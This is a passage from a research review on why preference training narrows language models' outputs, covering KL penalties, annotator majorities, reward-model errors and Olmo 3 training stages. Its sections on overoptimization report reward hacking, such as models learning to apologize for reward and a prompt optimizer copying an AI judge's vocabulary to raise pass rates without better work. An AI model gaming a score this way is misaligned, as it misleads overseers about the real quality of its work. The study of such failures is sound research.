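A popular explanation for diversity collapse is the direction of the KL penalty. The standard penalty is the reverse KL, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which averages over the trained model's answers. The forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's answers. Textbooks describe the reverse KL as mode-seeking and the forward KL as mass-covering. *TMPO* (2026), which describes a training method for diffusion models, explains that the forward KL grows without limit as a model's probability for some target answer approaches zero. A forward penalty would therefore seem to protect variety.

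The textbook contrast between reverse and forward KL comes from fitting a curve with one peak to a target with two. Minimizing the reverse KL fits the curve to one peak, while minimizing the forward KL stretches it over both. A language model can represent many peaks at once, and if it matches the target exactly, both divergences are zero. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example with two peaks in which the reward exactly corrects the reference model's errors. The optimum of the standard reverse-KL objective then has both peaks in the right proportions. Minimizing the reverse KL can therefore produce a varied model, provided that π* is varied.

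There is also a confusion about what the model is supposed to cover. The guarantee in *TMPO* concerns the forward KL from a target that already includes the reward. An engineer who only swaps the penalty in the RLHF objective is measuring the forward KL from the reference model, which leads to a different optimum. Setting the derivative of the new objective to zero, with a multiplier Λ to make the probabilities add up to 1, gives r(y) + β·π_ref(y)/π(y) = Λ, and hence

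π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)).

Λ must be larger than the highest reward, and *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same condition. Answers with equal rewards again keep their starting odds relative to each other. A higher reward makes an answer's denominator smaller and so its probability larger. As β shrinks, Λ falls towards the highest reward and the best answer gets nearly all the probability.

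The forward penalty concentrates probability less, though. If two answers start with equal probability and have rewards of 1 and 0.9, then at a β of 0.05 the reverse penalty gives a split of 88 to 12 and the forward penalty gives 81 to 19. At a β of 0.001, the reverse penalty leaves the second answer with a probability of about 1 in 10^43, while the forward penalty leaves it with 0.5%. A user might eventually see the second answer under the forward penalty, but the model has still collapsed by most standards.

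GX-Chen and colleagues report that neither penalty alone preserved variety in their experiments. They also mention a finding that group relative policy optimization (GRPO) may estimate the forward KL. GRPO is a popular reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer with others sampled for the same prompt. If the finding is right, some teams have been using a forward penalty without intending to.

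### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

The same formula has a political reading. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, treat annotators as voters and ask how well the trained model represents them. Suppose that a share p of annotators prefer y₁ to y₂ and the rest prefer y₂. A perfectly fitted Bradley-Terry model sets the reward gap to log(p/(1 − p)). Put into the odds formula, this gives

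π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · (p/(1 − p))^(1/β).

Training raises the majority's odds to the power 1/β. Slocum and colleagues report that β is usually between 0.01 and 0.1 for RLHF and DPO, so the exponent is between 10 and 100.

If 80% of annotators prefer the first answer, their odds are 4 to 1. With β at 0.1 and a reference model that favors neither answer, the trained model's odds are 4^10, or about a million to one, so it gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time. A 55/45 split among annotators becomes about 88/12 in the model's answers. With β at 1 and the same reference model, the trained model gives each answer as often as annotators prefer it, so it shows distributional pluralism with respect to its annotators.

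| Annotators' split | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.1 | Optimum at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 / 49 | 51 / 49 | 60 / 40 | 98 / 2 |
| 55 / 45 | 55 / 45 | 88 / 12 | minority gets about 2 in a billion |
| 80 / 20 | 80 / 20 | 99.9999 / 0.0001 | minority gets about 1 in 10^60 |

These figures are for rewards on the scale of the Bradley-Terry fit. Dividing every reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying β by ten, so β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

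The result also holds for more than two answers if people choose among them by a rule of the same form. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality. A higher minimum wage gets 55% of the votes, education and job training 20%, a universal basic income 15% and lower taxes on the wealthy 10%. With β at 0.1 and a neutral reference model, the optimal model's answer is the minimum wage more than 99.99% of the time, although 45% of respondents chose something else.

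They also apply the argument to wording, claiming that even if annotators only slightly prefer one of two synonyms, the optimal policy will still use one of them nearly always. Their formula supports this only for small β. At a β of 0.1, a 52/48 preference becomes 69/31, which leaves both words in regular use. At 0.01, it becomes about 3,000 to 1.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, had earlier named the extreme case "preference collapse", in which the model virtually disregards a minority's preferences. Without a KL penalty, a 51/49 split in preferences is enough to cause this collapse. They show that with the penalty, the model's shares match the annotators' only if β is 1 and the reference model is neutral.

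Reference models are rarely neutral, and their bias can outweigh the annotators' preferences. Suppose β is 1, the reference model gives the first answer 90% of the time and the second 10%, and annotators prefer the second 80% of the time. The optimal policy gives the first answer 69% of the time. Replacing the KL divergence with another f-divergence does not help, because the reference model's odds still multiply the result.

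Xiao and colleagues then checked whether the extreme case occurs in practice. Using Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, they sampled pairs of answers to the same prompt and computed how the reference model divided its probability between the two answers. The split was usually close to 0 or 100%, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect length is the reason, because the probability of an answer shrinks with each token.

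Comparing the probabilities of two individual answers gives only weak evidence about a model's opinions. Two long answers can differ a millionfold in probability even if the model takes each side equally often, because each side can be worded in many ways. To find out whether a minority view has vanished, one has to add up the probabilities of all the answers that express it.

Amplifying the majority can be useful when the minority's answers are mistakes. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and that researchers attribute much of this to random error. Two raters would disagree that often if every comparison split about 75 to 25. At a β of 0.1, the optimum would then give the less popular answer about once in 77,000 tries. If the 25% had misread the question, training would have removed their mistakes, as a majority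 vote should. But the objective does not distinguish mistakes from differences in values, so it would also remove the view of a minority that understood the question and disagreed.

### Why common answers can win even with equal rewards

The arguments so far concern the point at which training would end. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) examine the training process that leads there. They argue that maximizing average reward favors common outcomes even without a KL penalty, because the model produces them more often and so training reinforces them more often.

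Their analysis reduces the model to a single choice among outcomes. The model stores a number z for each outcome and chooses outcome i with a probability p_i proportional to e^(z_i). The advantage a_i is the outcome's reward minus the current average reward. Raising z_i slightly changes the average reward at the rate p_i·a_i, so training by small steps uphill moves z_i at that rate. Since log(p_i/p_j) is just z_i − z_j, the log-odds between two outcomes change at the rate

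p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j.

If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more common one gets the larger update. This increases its lead in probability, which increases the difference between the updates.

Suppose a model gives one right answer 50% of the time, another right answer 30% of the time and wrong answers 20% of the time. Right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, so the average reward is 0.8 and each right answer has an advantage of 0.2. Training pushes up each right answer by its probability times its advantage, which is 0.10 for the first and 0.06 for the second. Solving the equations puts the right answers at 78% and 21% when wrong answers have fallen to 1%, and at about 90% and 10% when wrong answers have fallen to 0.1%. The optimum with a KL penalty would have kept the two right answers at their original ratio of 5 to 3.

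Sinha and colleagues call the collapse inevitable, which is too strong. In this example the drift slows as the model improves, because the advantage of a right answer shrinks with the error rate. If all outcomes earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the probabilities stay the same, apart from sampling noise. Their proof covers only the reward, though they write that their equation holds with or without a KL penalty. With the penalty in the objective, training can settle at π*, where equally rewarded answers keep their starting odds relative to each other. A small β pulls only weakly toward π*, so a real run could drift a long way first. They also describe the penalty as opposing the collapse and needing careful tuning, which is closer to the mathematics.

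In one experiment, a model moved through a grid to one of two end points with equal rewards. There were 35 paths to the first and 7 to the second, so a model that chose evenly among the 42 paths would reach the first 83% of the time. The model trained with GRPO reached both end points early in training, but by the end nearly 100% of its samples went to the first, even with a bonus for varied choices. Some answers may have a similar advantage in language, since a model can express some ideas in more ways than others.

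This feedback loop could explain why runs in the 1-or-2 test lost one of two equally rewarded numbers. Most runs ended with the number that was more common at the start, as expected from such a loop, and luck in the early samples could explain the runs that ended with the other. However, the loop only arises when a model learns from its own samples, so the argument does not apply directly to DPO, which learns from a fixed set of recorded pairs.

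### Does the KL penalty cause collapse or prevent it?

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues describe the same penalty as a way to preserve variety, and Conjecture's 2023 reply to Janus expected it to protect RLHF models. The formula for the optimum seems to support this second view, because it leaves some probability on every answer that the reference model could give. The contradiction mostly disappears when we split the penalty into its two parts:

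−β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · (average of −log π(y)) + β · (average of log π_ref(y)).

The first average is the entropy of the trained model, so it rewards spreading probability more widely. The second is minus the cross-entropy, so it rewards answers that are likely under the reference model. In the standard objective, both have the same weight, β.

Suppose that they had separate weights, η for entropy and β for cross-entropy. The optimum would be

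π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/η) · exp(r(y)/η).

As η goes to zero, only the cross-entropy part remains, and the optimum collapses completely, putting all its probability on the single answer with the highest r(y) + β log π_ref(y). If β is zero and η is not, the model spreads its probability according to reward alone, and nothing keeps its output close to ordinary text.

When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B with an entropy term and no reference model, its perplexity was 2,344, compared with about 7 under the standard penalty, and its sentences did not read naturally. The cross-entropy part of the penalty helps keep the text natural, even though it favors the reference model's habits.

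Removing the KL penalty would make the collapse worse, so in that sense the penalty prevents it. But Slocum and colleagues make a good case against using one weight, β, for both the entropy term and the pull towards the reference. An engineer who wants the model to learn a lot from preferences chooses a small β, which also weakens the protection of variety. Raising β restores that protection but pulls the model back towards the reference. Slocum and colleagues propose weighting the two terms separately. Even then, the optimal distribution depends exponentially on the reward divided by the entropy weight η, so a small η sharpens it just as a small β does.

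However, an answer can keep some probability and still almost never appear. In the 80/20 example at a β of 0.1, the minority's answer keeps a probability of about one in a million. Someone would have to ask the question roughly 700,000 times to have an even chance of seeing it at least once. An experiment that draws 16 answers per prompt would almost certainly record no variety.

The KL penalty also does little to discourage a model from dropping answers. If a model discards half of the reference model's probability and rescales the rest, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69, so at a β of 0.1 the penalty is only 0.07 in reward. When the reference model gives two answers equal probability, always giving the better one raises the average reward by half of the gap between their rewards, so it beats an even split once the gap exceeds 0.14. On the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 0.14 means that about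 53.5% of annotators prefer the better answer. At that gap, the optimum lies between these two policies, with the better answer given 80% of the time.

### How close real training comes to the optimum

Xiao and colleagues state that their result assumes a perfectly flexible model and perfect training. In practice, engineers often stop training early, before the model drifts too far from the reference. They reply that stopping early reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because the target of training is still biased.

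GX-Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that their theory mainly describes the final optimum, and their more realistic experiment suggests that training can stop well short of it. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on ordinary chat prompts, using a reward model and two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. The average reward rose from 10.9 to 14.8 with one and to 15.6 with the other. On a separate set of creative prompts, the average number of functionally distinct answers went from 4.01 to 3.96 and 3.88, both within the standard error of about 0.25. Variety in meaning, measured with embeddings, fell by about an eighth, while variety in wording rose. These losses are modest compared with the near-total concentration that the formula allows, and some models trained by reinforcement learning alone have kept most of their variety.

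Training can miss the optimum in the other direction too, as the 1-or-2 test showed. Once an answer becomes very rare, the model stops producing it during training, so reinforcement learning has no samples it can use to restore the answer to the share π* assigns. The puzzling effect of a stronger KL penalty in Kirk and colleagues' experiment may also mean that their models had not settled at the optimum.

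## The case that faulty reward models drive the narrowing

The standard objective magnifies every gap in reward, whether or not the gap matches a real difference in quality. A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so some of its gaps are mistakes. These mistakes may cause much of the narrowing, because training shifts the language model towards answers the reward model overrates until it produces little else. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how excessive optimization can leave a model with most of its probability on a narrow set of "safe" answers that are of little use. If scoring mistakes are the main cause, engineers could recover variety by building better reward models, without changing the objective.

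### When the score rises and quality falls

Overoptimization means training so hard against an imperfect reward model that true quality falls while the score rises. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing an apology. A language model trained against it can earn a higher score by apologizing, whatever the question.

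Detecting a fall in true quality takes far more human judgments than researchers can usually afford. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model in place of people. This 6-billion-parameter "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained much smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels, optimized a language model against a proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell.

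They optimized in two ways, by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized model and the one it started from. The gain in gold score then followed two simple formulas:

best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

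The constants a and b depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. For best-of-n, the gain is largest at d = a/(2b) and falls back to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully at n up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more data gave higher peak gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and repeating the same data four times did not help. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, since the gold score at any given distance from the starting model was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

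DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows the same pattern. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the dataset. As the models moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted the curve well. With a small β, win rates peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO and the largest model were less prone to the decline.

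Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to an under-constrained training problem. The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of the recorded answers, so many different models can fit the recorded pairs equally well, including models that give high probability to answers nobody has compared. The fault can therefore be a gap in the preference data rather than a flaw in a reward model.

Newer kinds of reward have not removed the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a training run on medical questions where the reward came from rubrics (lists of grading criteria). On a harder medical benchmark, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

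### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. Suppose engineers have M comparisons and let the language model move a KL divergence of K from the reference model. The largest possible gain in true quality then grows roughly as

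√min(log M, K).

If K is well below log M, the limit on optimization holds quality back. Once K is above log M, the data can't support further gains, and more optimization risks making answers worse. The derivation assumes that answer qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution and that training uses the comparisons to try to pick a good draw.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs, then trained proxy reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. The peak gain followed √log M closely, though log M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, but did not train a language model against the proxies.

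More data therefore compensates only slowly for a faulty reward model. If the gain were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%. More data may not help variety either. The rule sets K at roughly log M, so an engineer who follows it would choose a larger K after collecting more comparisons, which allows the model to narrow further. For scale, a model that keeps only one in 400 of its equally likely answers has a KL divergence of about 6 from where it started.

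### How scoring errors remove good answers

Suppose two answers are equally good and equally likely under the reference model, but the reward model mistakenly scores one 0.3 higher. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy π* produces the overrated answer e³ ≈ 20 times as often as the other. The mistake is small on the Bradley-Terry scale, where it amounts to predicting that annotators would split 57/43 when they would actually split evenly.

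The effect is larger when there are many good answers. If a very large pool of equally good, equally likely answers has scores with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation s, the formula for π* gives a KL divergence of s²/(2β²) from the reference model. The effective number of answers then falls by a factor of exp(s²/(2β²)). With β at 0.1, that factor is 90 when s is 0.3 and about 3 when s is 0.15. On this account, a more accurate reward model would preserve much more variety, at least if training gets close to the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment on chat prompts suggests that it often does not.

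Random errors of this kind reduce variety without lowering quality, since all the answers in the pool are equally good. Even where quality varies, they need not make the gold score fall as optimization continues. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy score is the gold score plus independent normal noise, and the gold scores are also normal, then selecting for a higher proxy score always raises the expected gold score, only more slowly than it would without the noise. The fall in their experiments must have another source, such as errors that are larger for unusual answers. So scoring errors can narrow a model well before it is overoptimized in the strict sense.

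The direction of the errors determines which answers survive. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, works through an example with five possible outputs and two faulty scores. The table gives Wahi's inputs and the shares calculated from the formula for π* at β = 0.05 (Wahi's λ is 1/β). The last column shows the result if the reward model measured true quality perfectly.

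| Output | Share at start | True quality | Score A | Share after training on A | Score B | Share after training on B | Share after training on true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | under 0.1% | 0.90 | 89% | under 0.1% |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | under 0.1% | 0.50 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 20% | 0.85 | 11% | 99.9% |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 47% | 0.40 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
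| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 33% | 0.10 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Average true quality | 0.31 | | | 0.40 | | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Effective number of outputs | 3.1 | | | 2.8 | | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Score A overrates outputs d and e, which are mediocre or poor and were rare at the start. As β falls, average true quality rises from 0.31 to a peak of 0.67 at a β of about 0.17, then drops to 0.40, which is a small example of overoptimization. The effective number of outputs is still 3.2 at the peak, so here quality falls before variety does. Score B overrates output a, which is worthless and already common, and both quality and variety fall from the start.

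The perfect score leaves the least variety of all. The errors in score A happen to preserve some, because they roughly offset the different starting probabilities of c, d and e. In this example, then, correcting the reward model would greatly improve the answers and make them more uniform. (If several outputs had been equally good, correcting the score would have protected them from false gaps.)

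The kind of immediate decline that score B produces also occurs with real reward models. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) trained proxies on labels from a gold reward model and used them for best-of-n selection. In some cases the true reward collapsed as soon as selection began. The gap between proxy and true reward was larger when the labels were noisy or few, but it sometimes appeared with clean labels too.

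Wahi also describes a production system in which the optimizer edited a prompt instead of training a model. One edit copied an AI judge's preferred vocabulary, which raised the judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's precision at identifying defects did not change. Optimizing against a judge that rewards one vocabulary can therefore make the wording of explanations converge, even if the work gets no better or worse.

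### One score for people who disagree

Some false gaps come from combining annotators who judge by different standards. One annotator may care about brevity and another about detail, and the dataset usually doesn't record which standard each one used. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2024) shows that a reward model fitted to such pooled choices ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average win rate against the others.

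The result follows from the Bradley-Terry fit. Suppose annotators compare every pair equally often, and the reward model can assign any score to any answer. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives, for each answer y,

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ P(y over z),

where both sums run over the other answers z, and P is the share of annotators who choose y. The left side is larger for answers with higher scores. The order of the scores must therefore match the order of the total win rates on the right.

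Suppose, again for the question about car-free streets, that 55% of annotators rank broad expansion first, expansion with exemptions second and no change last. The other 45% rank exemptions first, no change second and broad expansion last. Broad expansion wins 55% of its comparisons, exemptions win 72.5% and no change wins 22.5%. The fitted score for exemptions is about 0.53 higher than for broad expansion, although a majority would choose broad expansion over either alternative. With β at 0.1 and a neutral reference model, the optimal policy recommends exemptions about 200 times as often as broad expansion.

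That may be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks exemptions last. But the majority's favorite has nearly disappeared from the model's answers, and the score does not show that people disagreed about it.

When groups want opposite things, a single score can fail to describe any of them. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty et al., 2024) proves a version of this. Suppose 60% of annotators choose answer A over answer B nine times out of ten, and the other 40% choose B nine times out of ten. The pooled annotators choose A 58% of the time, which makes A's score 0.32 higher than B's. The first group's choices alone imply a lead of 2.2 for A, and the second group's imply a lead of 2.2 for B. The pooled score therefore greatly understates the first group's preference and has the wrong sign for the second. Even with this small pooled lead, the optimal policy gives A about 96% of the time at a β of 0.1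 with a neutral reference model.

Chakraborty and colleagues propose fitting a separate reward model for each group and then maximizing the average reward of whichever group is worst off. In the example above, that would lead to an even mix of A and B, whatever the sizes of the groups. But treating groups fairly doesn't guarantee varied answers, because if a third answer were acceptable to both groups, the model could satisfy the objective by giving that answer every time.

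*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) examines how actual reward models score answers on which tastes differ, using human judgments from 25 annotators per item. Preference datasets often have about three. If people are evenly divided between two answers, three annotators will still all agree a quarter of the time, and the data will then record a clear preference that doesn't exist. Jiang and colleagues collected ratings of 15 answers to each of 50 open-ended prompts, and preferences on 10 pairs of answers per prompt.

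Jiang and colleagues compared average human ratings with the scores of six highly ranked reward models, four AI judges and the perplexities of 56 language models. Annotators often disagreed about which answer was better, and on some pairs their votes were spread almost evenly over the options. The automatic scores matched human ratings less closely on answers that annotators disagreed about most and on answers of similar quality. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models give different scores to answers that people like about equally, which leads training to overvalue one of them.

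The drop in correlation is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because correlations fall whenever the range of the data shrinks. If a score equals true quality plus an error of the same spread, its correlation with quality is 0.71. Among answers whose quality varies half as much, the correlation is 0.45, even though the errors are no larger. Answers of similar quality have a narrow range of quality by definition, and answers that divide annotators probably tend to have middling averages. The experiment does support the more modest claim that much of the difference in reward among answers people rate about equally is error, and that preference optimization will magnify this error along with everything else.

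### Which falls first, variety or quality?

If overoptimization were the main cause of the narrowing, variety should stay steady until true quality peaks, then fall. The available evidence from language models suggests otherwise.

In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model directly on the scores of an existing reward model, ArmoRM, and treated those scores as the truth. The proxy and the target were therefore identical, which made overoptimization impossible. Variety in meaning and style still fell throughout training, and the model's distribution over the first token of its answer became steadily more concentrated.

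Tomihari explains the narrowing without assuming errors in the reward. A language model represents each context as a vector, and in this model the vectors for different contexts pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61. As a result, when a sampled token receives a positive reward, part of the update raises that token's probability in other contexts too. Because the model mostly samples tokens that are already likely, the updates tend to make those tokens even more likely. Consistent with this, training on the high-reward part of the data left the first-token distribution much more concentrated than training on the low-reward part, with an entropy of 1.5 against 2.4.

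This experiment shows that diversity can fall without overoptimization. It doesn't rule out scoring errors as a cause, since ArmoRM is itself a learned model and people would disagree with some of its scores. Treating those scores as the truth removes the gap between proxy and target, but ArmoRM still scores some answers differently when people would find them equally good.

Quality also rose as variety fell in the Olmo 3 models that Karouzos and colleagues studied. On two news summarization tasks, win rates scored by an AI judge rose from 26–48% for the base model to 83–95% after full post-training. They also tested models trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone. The model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity on average, and the one rewarded for code kept 88%. So the loss of diversity depends on the kind of reward, even when both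 rewards target a specific skill.

Variety therefore seems to fall while measured quality is still improving. But AI judges may share some of the reward model's faults and miss a decline in quality that people would notice. Neither experiment follows a language model past a clear peak in true quality, so it is unclear whether the loss of variety speeds up at that point.

*SuperHF* (2023), which trained LLaMA models by repeated supervised fine-tuning guided by a reward model, gives some evidence of how hard optimization affects diversity. Without a KL penalty, the models reached the highest rewards but gave nearly identical completions. With a penalty weight of 0.35, the reward was slightly lower, and completions were almost as varied as the base model's. This contrasts with Kirk and colleagues' finding that a stronger penalty reduced diversity, perhaps because the training methods differ.

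Image and music models show the same pattern under hard optimization. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator with a rule-based reward for producing the requested objects in the right numbers and positions. Without a KL penalty, the reward rose from 0.63 to 0.94, while a separate predictor of human preference fell from 9.70 to 6.91 and diversity fell from 21.8 to 15.9. With a small penalty, the reward reached only 0.81, but the preference score rose to 10.17 and diversity barely changed, at 21.7. These figures come from the end of training, so they can't show whether the preference score or diversity fell first.

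Jonason, Casini and Sturm (2025), in *SMART*, trained a piano music generator against a model that predicts how much people enjoy a recording. After 200 steps with a KL penalty, 14 listeners rated its music 1.2 points higher on a ten-point scale. Training for 1,000 steps, and then also removing the penalty, raised predicted enjoyment further and made the pieces much more alike. Listeners did not rate pieces from those longer runs, so it is unknown whether the music had become worse or only more uniform.

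A faulty reward could explain the image and music results, but so could the objective alone, since removing the KL penalty concentrates probability even when the reward is accurate. To separate the two causes, researchers need to repair the reward while keeping the optimization strong. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) came close to this for text summaries in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*. They lowered the reward model's scores for answers that best-of-n sampling selected, while keeping the model consistent with the human comparisons. This made it less likely to overrate answers poorly covered by the data. A language model trained on the repaired scores without any KL penalty moved far from its starting point and still wrote good summaries. A cautious enough reward model can therefore preserve quality under strong optimization, but it does not protect variety once the KL penalty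 is gone.

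## Narrowing that begins before preferences are used

Typicality bias, the training objective and faulty reward models can reduce the variety of a model's outputs only once training on preferences begins. By then, supervised fine-tuning may already have removed much of that variety, and the answers that annotators compare may be very similar. If so, preference optimization is blamed for losses that come from the fine-tuning data and the answers being compared.

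### The loss at each stage

Karouzos and colleagues measured the variety of answers after every stage of Olmo 3's training. The Allen Institute for AI, which develops Olmo 3, publishes the intermediate models and the data. The researchers tested 13 models, each with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including news summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. They measured variety in four ways, including embedding distance and contradiction scores.

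The models belong to three lines. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, while Instruct models answer directly. Both lines go through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and then reinforcement learning. The six RL-Zero models go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table shows the change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the 15 tasks.

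| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In both of the longer lines, the largest loss of diversity occurs during supervised fine-tuning. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's steep fall to the source of its demonstrations. Only two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, generated its set of about 2.3 million worked answers, so the student learned to write like them. The Instruct data came from a wider range of sources, including three generations of GPT models.

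The losses varied widely between tasks. Karouzos and colleagues write that Think lost more than Instruct at this stage on all 15 tasks, but in their own breakdown Instruct lost more on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions (51% against 45%), and on WildBench, a set of requests from real users (61% against 52%). DPO increased diversity in at least one case. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, Instruct regained 21% of the base model's diversity during DPO, then lost 37% during reinforcement learning.

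Losses were steeper on questions about values. On prompts from PRISM, a dataset of conversations about values and contested topics, both lines ended with 78% less embedding distance than the base model. Think had lost 75% by the end of supervised fine-tuning, and Instruct 65%. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, Think lost 79% and Instruct 67%. Accuracy also fell, from 10.0% for the base model to 8.6% for Think and 8.1% for Instruct, so the lost diversity does not appear to come from removing misconceptions. Summaries of BBC-style news items from the XSum dataset also lost about as much diversity as the answers to PRISM prompts.

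The contradiction scores on PRISM complicate this. Karouzos and colleagues use a scale on which 1 is neutral and higher values mean that answers contradict each other on balance. The base model scored 1.09, Think 1.04 and Instruct 0.95. Think's answers had become very similar in embedding distance but still made incompatible claims. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether these contradictions reflect several stances or mere inconsistency.

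### Why the two lines are hard to compare

The Olmo team started Instruct's supervised fine-tuning from the fine-tuned Think model rather than the base model. The Think model had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity, and training on the Instruct data then restored some of it on average. The 38% in the table is the net result of both steps, so it does not measure how much diversity the Instruct data would have removed from the base model itself.

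Karouzos and colleagues credit the recovery to the broader data but acknowledge that it also reflects the effect of retraining a collapsed model. The two datasets also differ in other ways, since the Instruct data omit the written reasoning and add examples of function calls. A cleaner experiment would train the same base model on each dataset separately. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested the breadth of sources more directly. They found that fine-tuning on synthetic text from diverse sources can preserve more of the range of a model's outputs, which supports the view that broader data aided the recovery.

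The percentages also depend on the order of the stages. When DPO began, Think had 38% of the base model's diversity left, and DPO removed 4 points, about a tenth of what remained. Instruct had 62% left and lost 23 points, more than a third. DPO's effect may have looked small in the Think line only because there was little diversity left to remove. Both lines ended at nearly the same level.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine when and how sharply diversity falls, but not its final level. Two model lines that share an ancestor are weak evidence that different data lead to the same final level. Still, the result is a reason not to read the losses in the table as diversity that could have been kept. If the Olmo team had used broader demonstrations for Think, DPO might later have removed much of the variety they preserved.

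### What the 93% figure means

The RL-Zero models kept 93% of the base model's diversity. This does not necessarily contradict GX-Chen and colleagues' argument that the objective of reinforcement learning is designed to collapse, because their argument concerns the objective's optimum and its predictions depend on the rewards.

The RL-Zero recipe has no KL penalty and uses verifiable rewards, which a program can check, for example by running code against tests. Every correct answer therefore earns the same reward, and equally rewarded answers keep their starting proportions at the optimum, however small β is. So the theory does not predict that correct answers will become more alike. It predicts near-total collapse when β is small and a learned reward model gives good answers slightly different scores, but those conditions did not apply to the RL-Zero models.

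Most of the 15 tasks also lie outside what any one RL-Zero model was rewarded for. The model rewarded for mathematics wrote stories as varied as the base model's, with an embedding distance of 0.543 against 0.540. An AI judge preferred its stories to the base model's half the time, so they had apparently changed little. A high average over such tasks is therefore weak evidence about diversity on the tasks a model was rewarded for.

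On Alpaca, a set of open-ended instructions, three of the six models lost about half of their diversity, which fell from 0.319 to between 0.155 and 0.178. The model trained on general rewards lost the most, and the judge preferred its answers to the base model's 77% of the time. The model rewarded for following instructions lost nearly as much but won only 33% of its comparisons, so better answers alone don't explain the loss of diversity.

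The RL-Zero models had also learned far less than the others. On GSM8K they answered 50% to 61% of problems correctly at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. One exception, a model that trained for longer on code, solved 67% of the HumanEval programming problems at the first attempt, compared with 2% for the base model, and its embedding distance was slightly higher than the base model's. But the distance was 0.071 among its correct programs and 0.439 among all its programs, so most of the variety came from incorrect ones.

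The figure is still evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning quickly collapses a model's diversity regardless of the reward. The feedback loop that Sinha and colleagues describe had not progressed far in these runs. GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiment on chat prompts is more relevant to learned reward models, and the diversity losses there were also modest.

### Does the format of the answer cause the loss?

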